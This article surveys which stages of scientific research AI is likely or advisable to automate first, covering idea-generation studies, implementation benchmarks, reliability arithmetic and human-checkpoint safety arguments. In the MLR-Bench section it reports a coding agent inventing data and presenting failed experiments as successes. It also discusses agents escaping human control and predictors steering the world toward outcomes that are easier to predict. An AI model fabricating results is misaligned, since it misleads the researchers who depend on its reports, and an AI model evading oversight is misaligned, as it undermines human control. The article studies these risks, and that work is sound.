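# Which stages of scientific research to automate first: ideas, experiment design, implementation or writing

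## What are the stages of research, and what does it mean to automate one first?

Automating scientific research means using machines to choose questions, plan and run experiments, interpret the results or write them up. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. King considers Adam, a laboratory robot from his own group that studied yeast genes, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

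Adam worked in one narrow domain, but newer systems are much broader. In fields where an experiment is a computer program, they now attempt every part of a project. The AI Scientist, released in 2024, already went from idea to manuscript. These systems do some parts better than others, and researchers disagree about which parts will, or should, be automated first. One view puts ideas and experiment plans first, followed by carrying out the work and writing it up. The opposite view puts carrying out the work first and judgement about what is worth doing last.

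A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write prose or code. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or web search, over many steps towards a goal. An agent's scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

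### One project, four stages

Suppose a researcher wants small image classifiers to make fewer mistakes without costing more to train. Training changes a model's internal numbers in many steps, and a schedule sets the size of each step. The usual schedule shrinks the steps gradually. The researcher wonders whether keeping them large for most of the training and shrinking them sharply at the end would lower test error, the share of images not seen in training that the model gets wrong.

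Idea generation starts from earlier work and a general direction, and ends with a proposal. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a proposal into a problem, a gap in existing work, a motivation and a method. Here the problem is error at a fixed amount of training compute. The gap might be that earlier papers compared only gradual schedules. The motivation is the reason to expect success, perhaps a hunch that large steps stop the model from settling too early on a poor solution. The method is the new schedule itself.

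Experiment design means deciding what data, comparisons, measures and controls would show whether the proposal is right. The plan might call for three collections of images, the usual schedule as the comparison, five repeat runs from different random starting points, and test error as the measure. It should also include equal effort in tuning each schedule, because a researcher who tries twenty versions of the new schedule and one of the old will probably find that the new one wins, even if it is no better. A mistake at this stage can lead to clean results that don't test the proposal.

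Implementation means carrying out the plan to get results. Someone adds the schedule to the training code, launches thirty runs (two schedules, three collections, five repeats), fixes the ones that crash and collects thirty error rates. Some of this work consists of verifiable tasks, whose results a program can score automatically. Lowering a model's test error is verifiable because a script can compute the error, but finding out whether the schedule was worth studying isn't.

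Paper writing turns the idea, the plan and the results into a reasoned manuscript with references. The writer has to decide what the results support, how they fit with earlier findings and which doubts to admit.

Si and colleagues test AI systems on idea generation, experiment design and paper writing, taking the input for each stage from a finished human paper. A system's bad idea therefore cannot lower its score on experiment design. This makes the comparison of stages fair, but the scores only measure how well a system works from sound inputs, which it will not always have when it runs a whole project.

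### Where the division is artificial

In practice, research projects return to earlier stages. If the new schedule does better in short training runs but worse in long ones, the researcher has a different idea and needs a new plan to test it. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, present research as a sequence but warn that it is not strictly linear, since a reviewer's criticism can send a finished paper back for more experiments. King describes research as a loop, in which observations have to revise the knowledge that produced the hypothesis. So "automating idea generation" could mean producing a first proposal from the literature, or a fifth proposal after four have failed, which depends on interpreting results well.

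Analysis is the hardest activity to assign to a stage. Computing the average error for each schedule belongs to implementation, while concluding that the gain is real but limited to short runs is part of the paper's argument. Kong and colleagues put the interpretation of results in the same stage as coding and experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes analysis a separate stage that feeds into new ideas.

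Two recent surveys draw the other boundaries differently. Kong and colleagues use eight stages, with no separate stage for experiment design, and continue past the manuscript to peer review, revision and publicity. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) uses six. It separates experimental preparation from execution, and it separates scientific writing, which turns results into a narrative, from the generation of a complete paper. The preparation stage includes generating the analysis code as well as choosing variables and datasets.

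Which stage to automate first can depend on where coding is classified. Chan and colleagues count writing and debugging code as part of experiment design, and they report that AI agents have made significant gains in coding in recent years. Under their classification, experiment design is well on its way to automation. But if coding counts as implementation, as in the schedule project, those gains belong to implementation, and design may have made little progress toward automation.

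### Help, supervision and autonomy

A claim that AI has automated a stage can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, AI helps with the stage, as when a researcher designs the experiment and asks a language model for a list of earlier schedules to compare. In supervised automation, an agent does the stage and a person approves the result before the project moves on. In unsupervised automation, the result goes straight to the next stage.

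Most published scales are finer versions of this division. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, has five levels, from research by humans alone to research that needs no human for its routine progress. Its important boundary is between work that people routinely verify and work that they do not, regardless of how many stages a system covers. The AI Scientist covers the whole project but still belongs to the supervised band, because people have to judge whether its results are valid and new.

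King's scale of autonomy runs from 0 to 5, and a system at level 5 identifies important problems for itself. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from reliability and scientific significance, because a tightly constrained system may make an important discovery while a fully independent one produces trivial or incorrect work. A high autonomy level is therefore not evidence that a stage is going well.

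A single autonomy level for a whole project also hides too much. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open mathematics model, rates AI's autonomy in research and development task by task, with ratings from the second to the fourth of five levels. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces levels with four questions: who chooses the aim, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and recovers from failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In the schedule project, a person might choose the aim and judge the evidence, while an agent does the rest. The same paper warns against quoting only the hours a system ran unattended. That figure leaves out the work people did to build the apparatus beforehand and any confirmation of the results by hand afterwards.

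The step from supervised to unsupervised work may be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking. In the model, the worker's gain rises in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always all or nothing, and a tiny difference in the worker's skill at catching errors can reverse it. This result is theoretical, assumes rational workers and includes no observations of laboratories, but it gives a reason to doubt that supervision will decline gradually as AI improves.

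### When is AI reliable enough to take over a stage?

AI is reliable at a stage when its success rate is high enough that checking its work, and redoing what fails, costs less than doing the work without it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, give the arithmetic. If an expert tries the model once, reviews the output and does the task by hand whenever the output is not good enough, the expected time is

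M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the share of outputs that pass. This is less than H only when w is greater than (M + R) / H. Experts on these tasks needed 404 minutes for the work and 109 for the review. The model therefore had to succeed slightly more than 27% of the time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. Those models are now old and the tasks were mostly office work, but the formula applies to research just as well.

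The success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how much effort it takes to check the work compared with doing it, and this ratio differs greatly between stages. A script can check a test error with almost no effort, so an agent that fails nine times in ten may still be worth running. An expert may need nearly as long to vet an experiment plan as to write one, in which case the agent needs a very high success rate.

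Ideas are unusual because testing one can take far more resources than thinking of it. Only the experiment can settle whether the schedule was a good idea, and that takes thirty training runs. A human's idea needs the same experiment, so those runs shouldn't count against delegation, though the formula taken literally would count them and rule out delegation at any success rate. The comparison depends instead on whether the machine's proposals fail more often than a person's, and on how many of the bad ones a reader can weed out beforehand.

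The formula also leaves out the failures that a reviewer misses. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a checker who needs time to find an error and sometimes misses it. Checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time needed to deal with an error later instead of repairing it when it is caught. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

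Unsupervised automation therefore requires a much higher success rate than supervised automation. A success rate of 27% was enough to make delegation with review worthwhile on the GDPval tasks, whereas Lijo's worker should keep checking until the AI is right more than 99% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, and Lijo chose the costs for illustration, so the exact gap means little. But it is large enough that a stage could be worth delegating with review long before the AI is reliable enough to work unchecked.

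Showing that a system has crossed the upper line also takes many checked examples. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 checked drafts of the same kind, all free of errors, to establish an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence. A group that completes twenty research projects a year would need more than seventeen years to collect that many, though it might collect enough small coding tasks in weeks. This makes short, repetitive work a better candidate for unsupervised automation than work done once per project, such as choosing a question.

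A success rate is an incomplete measure of an agent's performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it still works when conditions change slightly, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A supervisor has less to check when failures are predictable. If an agent fails only when a training run spans several machines, the supervisor can check just those runs, whereas an agent that fails equally often but at random has to be checked on every run.

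### Three meanings of "first"

People use "first" in three senses when they make claims like "idea generation will be automated first", and evidence for a claim in one sense may not support it in another.

The first sense is a forecast about which stage will become automatable soonest. *AutoResearch AI*, for example, observes that literature search, drafting and coding have been comparatively easy to automate, while validation, rejecting weak results and interpretive judgement have been harder. Researchers can test such a forecast by measuring success rates and how much work it takes to check the output. The forecast matters even to people who do not want to automate anything, because, as Chan and colleagues argue, the order in which technologies arrive can have large consequences. They worry that AI may speed up work on new capabilities sooner than work on safety, where progress is harder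 to measure.

"First" can also mean the stage that people should hand over before the others. Kong and colleagues recommend using AI to reduce the mechanical labour of retrieval, coding and drafting while researchers keep responsibility for experiment design, interpretation and argument. Such advice depends partly on what AI can do, but also on how much harm an error would do, who answers for it and which skills scientists want to keep. For these other reasons, a laboratory could decide that a person should write its experiment plans even if it accepts that AI writes excellent ones.

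In the remaining sense, "first" describes a dependency, where one stage has to be automated before automating another is worthwhile. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct when it is proposed, so judges rate how new and plausible it looks. The real check comes from carrying out the idea. If an agent proposes a hundred training schedules overnight and the laboratory can test four a week, the last result arrives almost six months later. Machines could therefore master idea generation first, and it would still bring little benefit until implementation catches up.

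## Why might idea generation and experiment design be automated first?

The case for starting with ideas and experiment plans combines a forecast, that AI will master this work soonest, with a recommendation, that people should hand it over while they go on running the experiments themselves. Several authors hold parts of this case, but none of the works below makes all of it. Put together, the parts give four premises:

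1. Ideas and experiment plans are text, which language models produce cheaply and in bulk.
2. A person can reject a bad plan before anyone spends money on it.
3. When people carry out the plans, a human checkpoint remains, meaning that a person must approve the work before anything acts on the world.
4. Implementation is harder to automate, because it needs a long chain of correct steps or, in many laboratories, hands.

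Someone could accept the forecast that idea generation and experiment design will be automated first and still prefer a different order. The forecast depends only on text being easy to produce and implementation being difficult. The recommendation to automate these stages first also depends on having people who can stop bad plans.

Chenglei Si's 2025 slides, *How Far Are We From Automating AI Research*, give the plainest illustration of how easily AI can produce text: a generator produces a thousand or more ideas, and an executor finds out which of them work. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) agree that AI can produce ideas at scale but add that it cannot yet carry them out. The closest support on rejecting bad plans comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a person choose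 among an AI system's proposals and concluded that even this simple collaboration can be effective.

The idea of a checkpoint comes from work on AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without agency, by which they mean the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI telling people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But he would be just as happy for the AI to control laboratory robots, so the essay gives no reason to keep people running the experiments.

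Zhu and colleagues come closest to stating the whole case, in a paragraph that presents an alternative to their own view. In it, AI would concentrate on its strengths, such as idea generation, and humans would run the experiments. They justify this by saying that language models plan and verify badly, but they don't mention the value of a human checkpoint.

### The 2024 comparison of human and AI ideas

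Much of the early support for the forecast came from an experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from (24 people did both, but nobody reviewed their own). Every idea had to be about prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model. The experimenters chose this subject because prompting projects need little computing hardware, so other researchers could later carry out the ideas.

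The human writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

The AI system was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each of seven topics, it retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Software removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 per topic. To rank them, the model compared proposals in pairs over five rounds, with a point for each win. The experimenters had tested this ranker on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it had picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. In total, the system produced 28,000 short ideas, of which roughly 1,400 were distinct and 49 reached the reviewers. The first author also chose 49 by hand from the same pool, and only 17 ideas appeared in both sets.

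To make the comparison fair, the experimenters matched each human idea with an AI idea on the topic the human writer had chosen, in case AI ideas clustered on safer topics. All proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and in a small test experts then did no better than chance at telling human ideas from AI ideas. The first author checked that the rewriting had not changed the content of the human ideas. Two to four reviewers assessed each idea, none of them from the writer's institution.

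The reviewers gave these average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up whether the experimenters treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. Their deficit in feasibility was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the overall lead of the ideas the AI had ranked itself. But the AI ideas picked by a human scored significantly higher overall than the human ideas in two of the three analyses, and their lead narrowly missed significance in the third.

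The result was real, and it surprised two of the three authors, who had expected to find no difference. But the study compared the best of a large pool of AI ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10), so the scoring favoured the quality in which AI did best. Novelty on paper also turned out to be a poor guide to how ideas fared in practice. In preliminary results from Si's slides, the AI ideas no longer led after researchers had carried out some ideas of each kind.

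The experiment gives much weaker support for automating experiment design. Each proposal included an experiment plan, and several of the reviewers' recurring complaints about the AI proposals were about these plans. Some plans used datasets that could not test the claim or left out an obvious comparison. Others described the method too vaguely for reviewers to tell how it would be carried out.

### The implementation gap

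Zhu and colleagues took the success of AI ideas as given and asked why AI systems had still produced no major discovery in computer science. Their answer, in May 2025, was that the systems could not carry out the work needed to verify their ideas. They called this the implementation gap and supported it with the best scores then available on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
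| MLE-Bench | Win medals in machine-learning competitions | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| PaperBench | Replicate machine-learning papers from scratch | o1 | 26% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | Write working code for algorithms described in papers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% |
| ML-Dev-Bench | Complete machine-learning development tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of published papers | GPT-4o | 55.6% |

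Models of the same period did extremely well on short programming problems. OpenAI's o3 ranked in the 99.8th percentile of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models struggled once code had to run as part of a real experiment. They report that on PaperBench, o1 earned 43.4% of the credit for writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% for running code successfully and 0.7% for matching the original results. Because the writing and running scores come from different models, they don't show how much either model's score fell between the two steps.

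They also had an AI reviewer grade 28 papers by five end-to-end systems, which carry a project through all four stages. No system averaged above 4.63 out of 10, where 6 means acceptable, and the reviewer found experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers. It also raised doubts about the novelty of 25, which counts against the paper's starting assumption that AI-generated ideas are good.

This evidence doesn't measure ideas and implementation on a common scale, so it can't show whether AI is better at one than the other. The 26% score for replicating papers comes from checking work against a known result, while the 5.64 for novelty comes from reviewers' impressions. The figures show that implementation was unreliable in early 2025, but the claim that idea generation was more reliable depends on the reviewers' ratings.

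Zhu and colleagues also use "implementation" to mean more than carrying out a plan. They count failures of "coherent experimental design" as part of the gap, and their category of experimental weakness includes design and analysis as well as execution. If design is a separate stage, their evidence places part of the bottleneck there. That supports a forecast that idea generation will be automated first, but counts against a forecast that experiment design will be automated alongside it.

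Zhu and colleagues define an AI scientist as a system that can both form ideas and test them, and they call on the field to close the gap between the two. If ideas are already plentiful and tests are scarce, that recommendation favours working on automating tests rather than ideas. They grant that an AI system that left the experiments to people could be a success if it made scientists ten times as efficient. But people would run the experiments only because the machines do them poorly, and that reason would disappear once the machines improved. The only work they say should stay mainly with people is part of the training of doctoral students, such as testing ideas, because they worry that students will otherwise not learn to do research.

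### Long chains of steps

The paper's explanation for the gap applies more broadly than its benchmark scores. An experiment consists of many steps that depend on each other, and Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models lose coherence as a chain of reasoning grows and perform up to 39% worse on average when a task runs over many turns of conversation. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step project correctly only about 37% of the time if any mistake ruins the project.

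By the same arithmetic, if the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of finishing correctly rises to about 90%, even if it makes just as many mistakes at first. Code suits such repairs because many mistakes crash the program or fail a test, whereas a poor research question triggers no such error.

This difference also affects training. Zhu and colleagues expected that teaching a model to do research by trial and error would be very expensive, because every trial is a whole experiment. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe a system built only to generate proposals. They see idea generation as the harder stage to train, because a program can't directly verify a reward for a proposal as it can for code. As a substitute, they scored each proposal partly on its apparent quality and partly on its similarity to what human researchers went on to do.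 In October 2026 they wrote that most progress in automated research was in the stages after idea generation, the reverse of the order that Zhu and colleagues had described 17 months earlier.

Failures that appear during implementation may begin earlier. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports four attempts to take an idea to publication with as little human help as possible. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, but the researchers found the system's lack of expertise most prominent in hypotheses, plans and the evaluation of results, which called for scientific judgement more than coding. In one case, the system went ahead with testing its hypothesis although its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below established levels. This made the comparison meaningless, even though the code ran.

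The argument that idea generation and experiment design might be automated first is stronger when experiments require physical work. In the Virtual Lab, described in CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, a person poses a question, AI agents develop a strategy and run virtual experiments, and real laboratories validate the results. Robots may eventually do some of that physical work, but Amodei points out that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, which would slow an automated laboratory just as it slows a human one.

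### Cheap text and good judgement

Proposals are certainly easy to produce, but it is harder to show that a large supply contains many good ones and that a person or machine can find them.

The supply of AI ideas is less varied than it looks. Of every 4,000 ideas in the 2024 experiment, the software discarded about 3,800 as near-duplicates, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the system wrote more. In a study of more recent agents, Si, Chu and colleagues, a different group from the Stanford one, classed 78.4% of AI ideas as combinations of elements from the papers supplied to the system. In a sample of 20 that they checked by hand, 17 AI ideas fitted this description and none of the corresponding human ideas did. Combination is not a fault in itself, and Liu and colleagues deliberately build proposals by carrying a solution from one field into another. But a system that mostly recombines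 the papers it is given may miss questions that those papers do not suggest.

Judging the ideas was harder still for the 2024 models. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked several AI evaluators to separate the reviewers' highest-rated ideas from the lowest-rated, the best was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, in fields from biology and chemistry to social science, and asked them to judge hypotheses that language models had proposed for puzzles in their own work. The title suggests that the models have no shortage of proposals.

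However, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes outperforming human experts. This is a useful form of judgement, but it is narrower than choosing a research question, because someone has already supplied both ideas and decided what counts as doing better.

Experiment plans are text, but some are harder to produce than others of the same length. King distinguishes inventing an experiment from selecting one. Adam, the yeast robot, chose its own experiments, but only from a type its makers had defined, and King finds that all existing AI scientists are limited in the classes of experiment they can perform. In the training-schedule project, a model can easily fill in a standard plan with datasets, repeats and an error rate. It is harder to see that none of the standard measures would reveal why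 the new schedule works, and to devise a new measure that would.

### What it takes to reject a bad plan

Rejecting a proposal costs far less than carrying it out. In the 2024 experiment, a review took 32 minutes on average and cost $25, while the average payment for carrying out one project was about $3,200, according to Si's slides. Three reviews cost about 2% of that. The share should be even smaller in fields with expensive experiments, since the experimenters chose prompting partly because it is cheap.

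The saving shrinks when there are many proposals to review. Three reviews for each of the 200 distinct ideas on a single topic would cost $15,000 and take about 320 hours of expert time. The same money would pay for nearly five finished projects. A laboratory could have the AI discard most of the ideas first, but it would then be relying on the AI's judgement about which ideas people should see.

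Reading a proposal also reveals only some of its faults. Si, Yang and Hashimoto split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups picked the same ideas as best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 66% in a similar test on full papers at a major AI conference. How a proposal was judged therefore depended heavily on who read it, although low agreement does not prove that the reviewers were wrong.

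If a plan to compare a new training schedule with an old one tunes them unequally, a competent reader can spot the flaw within minutes and send the plan back. The same reader cannot tell from the plan whether the new schedule works. Human review is therefore a better safeguard against badly designed experiments than against ideas that fail.

One well-known study that seemed to show this division of labour succeeding in a real workplace is not usable as evidence. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed that an AI tool at a large American company had automated 57% of "idea-generation" tasks among 1,018 materials scientists, who moved to evaluating the tool's suggestions and discovered more materials as a result. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both referred to the study, according to Stanford's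 *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research", or in the data behind it, and asked for the preprint's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who were thanked in a footnote to the paper, also disowned it.

### People as the checkpoint

The safety argument depends on the difference between proposing and acting, so it doesn't require AI to have better ideas than people. Bengio and colleagues want to build a system called Scientist AI (unrelated to The AI Scientist) that would generate theories to explain data, estimate how probable they are, and use those probabilities to design experiments. It would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. The researchers expect it to speed up science without the risk that an AI agent with the wrong goals escapes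 human control.

They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument. A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If it had learned to maximize its long-term accuracy, for example, it might favour answers that make the world easier to predict. A forecast can also come true because someone made it. They propose remedies such as training the system on an objective that does not depend on real-world outcomes, and asking it for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist.

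Scientist AI is a research plan, and today's idea generators do not have these protections. The system in the 2024 experiment was an ordinary language model with a search tool. With systems like that, the safety of automating ideas first depends almost entirely on the people who carry out the plans and how well they understand them. Amodei compares this arrangement to a laboratory head working with graduate students, and students often run experiments that they would not have chosen and cannot fully assess. A student would probably refuse an obviously dangerous step but could easily miss a harmful purpose spread over several harmless-looking experiments.

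Concern for human control can also support the opposite order. Chan and colleagues observe that if AI took over routine coding and the running of experiments, researchers would have more time for oversight, though they might use it to make faster progress instead. But researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. Continuing to do this work would preserve that knowledge but leave them less time for checking.

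## How do the stages compare when each is tested separately?

To test the forecast that AI will master ideas and plans first, researchers need to compare several stages using the same systems, or at least the same scoring method. Zhu and colleagues had neither. A few studies since 2025 have tried to make this comparison, but they rank the stages differently from one another.

### Matching the choices of human researchers

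Si and colleagues published their comparison in November 2026. Their test, AutoHRS (AutoResearcher–Human Research Similarity), measures how many of the choices in a human paper an AI agent also makes when it starts from the same material. They used 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper supplied one task for every stage except implementation, for a total of 456 tasks.

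For idea generation, the agent received summaries of reference papers and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety". For experiment design, it received the human authors' idea, and for writing, it received their idea, plan and findings. It had no internet access, so it could not look up the finished paper.

A language model turned each human paper into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which people checked and revised. Another language model scored the agent's work against the checklist, giving 1 for Yes, 0.5 for Partial and 0 for No. The questions are grouped, and each stage's score is a weighted average of the group averages.

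Suppose the training-schedule project were one of the 152 papers. Its checklist might contain two questions about comparisons: whether the plan compares the new schedule with the usual one, and whether it gives both the same amount of tuning. A plan that includes the usual schedule but only promises to tune "carefully" would earn 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. If it also averaged 1 on its objective, 0.5 on its setup, 0.5 on its evaluation protocol and 0 on further analysis, its score would be

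0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.55

The agents' real plans averaged 0.36:

| Part of the plan | Weight | Average score | Questions marked Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (the claims to test) | 0.10 | 0.52 | 42% |
| Setup (data, models, training choices) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 22% |
| Comparisons (rival methods, fair conditions) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 29% |
| Evaluation protocol (measures, repeats, uncertainty) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 26% |
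| Further analysis (such as removing one component at a time) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 30% |

The agents did best on the objective, the part most nearly stated in the idea they were given. On the details, they tended to choose popular models and standard measures, and seldom proposed a measure designed for the specific question.

Writing scored much higher, at 0.65. The agents came closest to the human papers in how they framed the research (0.72) and connected evidence to claims (0.70), and were furthest from them in how they ordered the material (0.58). Ideas scored lowest, at 0.29 for the best idea per paper. For those ideas, 42% of the questions about the research problem earned a Yes, compared with only 12% of the questions about the method.

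Even 0.29 overstates the agent's performance. The agent could propose any number of ideas, and Si and colleagues counted only the one closest to the human idea, which nobody could have identified without the human paper. The average over all the ideas was 0.15.

### What a resemblance score leaves out

On these figures, AI scores lowest at the stage that the forecast puts first. A low score does not mean that the work was bad, because the score measures resemblance to the human idea. A better idea that went in another direction would score close to zero. Si and colleagues chose resemblance because the novelty and value of a new idea are hard to establish without extensive validation.

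This choice probably affects some stages more than others. A broad field has room for many good ideas, but there are fewer good ways to test a particular idea, and perhaps fewer still to write up a particular set of results. Scores could therefore rise from stage to stage even if the agent were equally good at all of them. The study didn't include a second team of human researchers working from the same references and broad direction, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from this. If that team's ideas also scored about 0.29, the agents would be matching people.

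The tasks also become easier because the human authors have already made most of the decisions by the writing stage. Si and colleagues tried to limit this advantage by asking only about writing choices that a competent author could have made differently, such as which finding to present as the main one. The agent still started from results good enough for one of the conference's featured papers.

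The idea score rose steadily as the experimenters narrowed the agent's research direction, in four steps, from a broad field to a specific topic. It also varied by kind of paper, from 0.49 for empirical analyses to 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for new benchmarks, with 20 papers of each kind. These differences are larger than the 0.07 gap between the best ideas and the experiment plans, so a different mix of papers could easily reverse the order of those two stages, though it would be less likely to change writing's lead.

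The AutoHRS scores seem reasonable but imprecise. Three researchers rated 20 examples by hand, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.64 to 0.70, depending on the stage, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation would probably be weaker on new examples, because Si and colleagues picked the weights that gave the highest correlation with human judgments.

Another limit is that the main results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model well behind the strongest models of late 2026, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Si and colleagues needed a model whose training data ended before the papers appeared, because a newer one might have been trained on them. Smaller checks with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave similar scores. The much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 helped prepare or judge the material but did not attempt the research tasks. Any test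 built on published papers will have this lag, so the scores are better evidence of how the stages rank than of what AI can do now.

### Adding code to the comparison

In *ARAC*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that does include some implementation. They compared 11 research systems, all using the language model Kimi K2.6, on tasks from 200 ICLR papers. In the coding task, each system gets a description of the human researchers' method and has to write working code, which they check function by function. They score ideas partly on internal consistency and partly against points that authors and reviewers in the same subfield tend to raise, so a good idea can score well without copying the human researchers' idea.

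On average, the systems earned 66% of the points for code, 64% for writing and 56% for ideas. These gaps mean little by themselves because the points reward different things at each stage, so it is safer to compare systems within a stage. Claude Code, without any added research tools, wrote the best code of the 11 systems (82% of the points) but had the worst ideas (44%), so being good at coding evidently does not make a system good at coming up with ideas. When Cui and colleagues added packages of research instructions to Claude Code, its ideas and writing improved but its code did not.

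The system with the highest total score earned 80% of the points for code and 70% for both ideas and writing. This is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' claim that the experiment stage is the main bottleneck. The coding task also leaves out much of what makes implementation difficult, because the systems did not have to use the code to discover anything new.

### High ratings and invented results

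Graders can also rate the quality of the work directly, without a human paper to compare it with. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, took this approach with 201 topics from machine-learning workshops. Two language models rated the work at each stage from 1 to 10. The systems date from early 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Stage | Topics | Average overall rating |
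|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | 7.7–8.1 |
| Detailed proposal | 201 | 7.5–8.2 |
| Experiments | 10 | No higher than 7 |
| Paper writing | 10 | 5.9–6.6 |
| Whole project | 10 | 3.8–4.7 |

In MLR-Bench, ideas scored highest and writing did poorly, the reverse of the AutoHRS result. Much of the difference in writing probably comes from the inputs. The AutoHRS agents wrote up human researchers' findings, whereas the MLR-Bench agents wrote up another agent's output. The MLR-Bench papers scored 7.3 to 8.1 for clarity but only 5.1 to 6.1 for soundness, and Chen and colleagues suspect that weak experiments lowered the overall ratings.

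Many of those experiments produced fabricated or invalid results. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 80% for coding agents, but this comes from 8 of 10 tasks by a single agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When its code crashed or a necessary component was missing, the agent often generated artificial data and continued as though the experiment had worked, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random choices that should have scored about 0.5. The AI judges, which could read the code and logs, caught more.

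MLR-Bench does not score experiment design separately, but splits it between the proposal and the experiments. An average score for "experimentation" would hide a difference between two coding agents that Chen and colleagues describe in conference slides. Claude Code designed novel experiments, but their results were often not robust, while OpenAI's Codex ran experiments reliably but could not design novel ones.

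The high ratings for ideas are somewhat suspect. One of the AI judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave all 201 proposals written by o4-mini an overall score of 8 out of 10, which is no help in finding the good ones. Chen and colleagues recruited ten experts to check the AI judges, and the judges differed from the experts about as much as the experts differed from each other. However, the experts reviewed finished papers, so their agreement is little evidence that the ratings of ideas are reliable. The problem persists with newer models. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) reports that when models write ideas from a fixed reading list, the strongest now get similar scores near the top of the scale.

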